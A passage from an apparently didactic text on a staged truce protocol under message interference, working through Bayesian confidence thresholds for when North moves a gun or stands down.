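3. An agent that hears nothing reports possible interference to the other side and to a neutral relay, much as Article 3 requires. The report doesn't change the timetable.
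4. At noon, unless either side has cancelled, each side moves one gun off a ridge that the other can see.
5. A side that sees the other's gun leave stands down fully at dawn, unless it receives a cancellation. The sender must lodge any cancellation with the relay by midnight. A side that doesn't see the gun leave puts its own gun back.

Suppose the ring blocks every copy of South's "ready". Under "no message, no deal", that would end the truce, but here the result depends on what North believes. North starts 85% sure that South is willing. It thinks the ring has a 30% chance of stopping a "ready" from a willing South, and that an unwilling South would stay silent 60% of the time. The payoffs and the 20% chance that an unwilling South moves its gun are the same as before.

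| What North sees | North's confidence that South is willing | What North does |
|---|---|---|
| No message from South | 74% | Moves its gun |
| South's gun leaves the ridge | 93.4% | Stands down at dawn |

North moves its gun because it thinks there is a 79% chance that South will move too, and the first step requires only 71%. South has received North's "ready" and knows that North will act at noon with or without a reply, so it doesn't need to know whether its own message arrived. The truce goes ahead even though the ring has blocked the confirmation. If the whole stand-down had been a single step, North's 74% confidence would have been far too low.

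However, North has 93.4%, only slightly more than the 92.3% it needs to finish. North should stay armed if there is more than about a 1% chance that South will change its mind overnight and the ring will stop the cancellation.

The procedure also works less well against a ring that rarely strikes. If North thinks the ring has only a 10% chance of stopping the message, South's silence looks more like a refusal. North's confidence drops to 49%, and it keeps its gun on the ridge. Cancelling early should therefore carry no penalty, so that unwilling sides cancel instead of staying silent. If they stayed silent only 20% of the time, North's confidence would be back at 74%, even with this ring.

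The ring could instead hide the ridge behind smoke. North would then see nothing at noon and put its gun back. The truce would fail, which the proofs show is sometimes unavoidable when nothing gets through, but North would lose at most 0.5 instead of 22.
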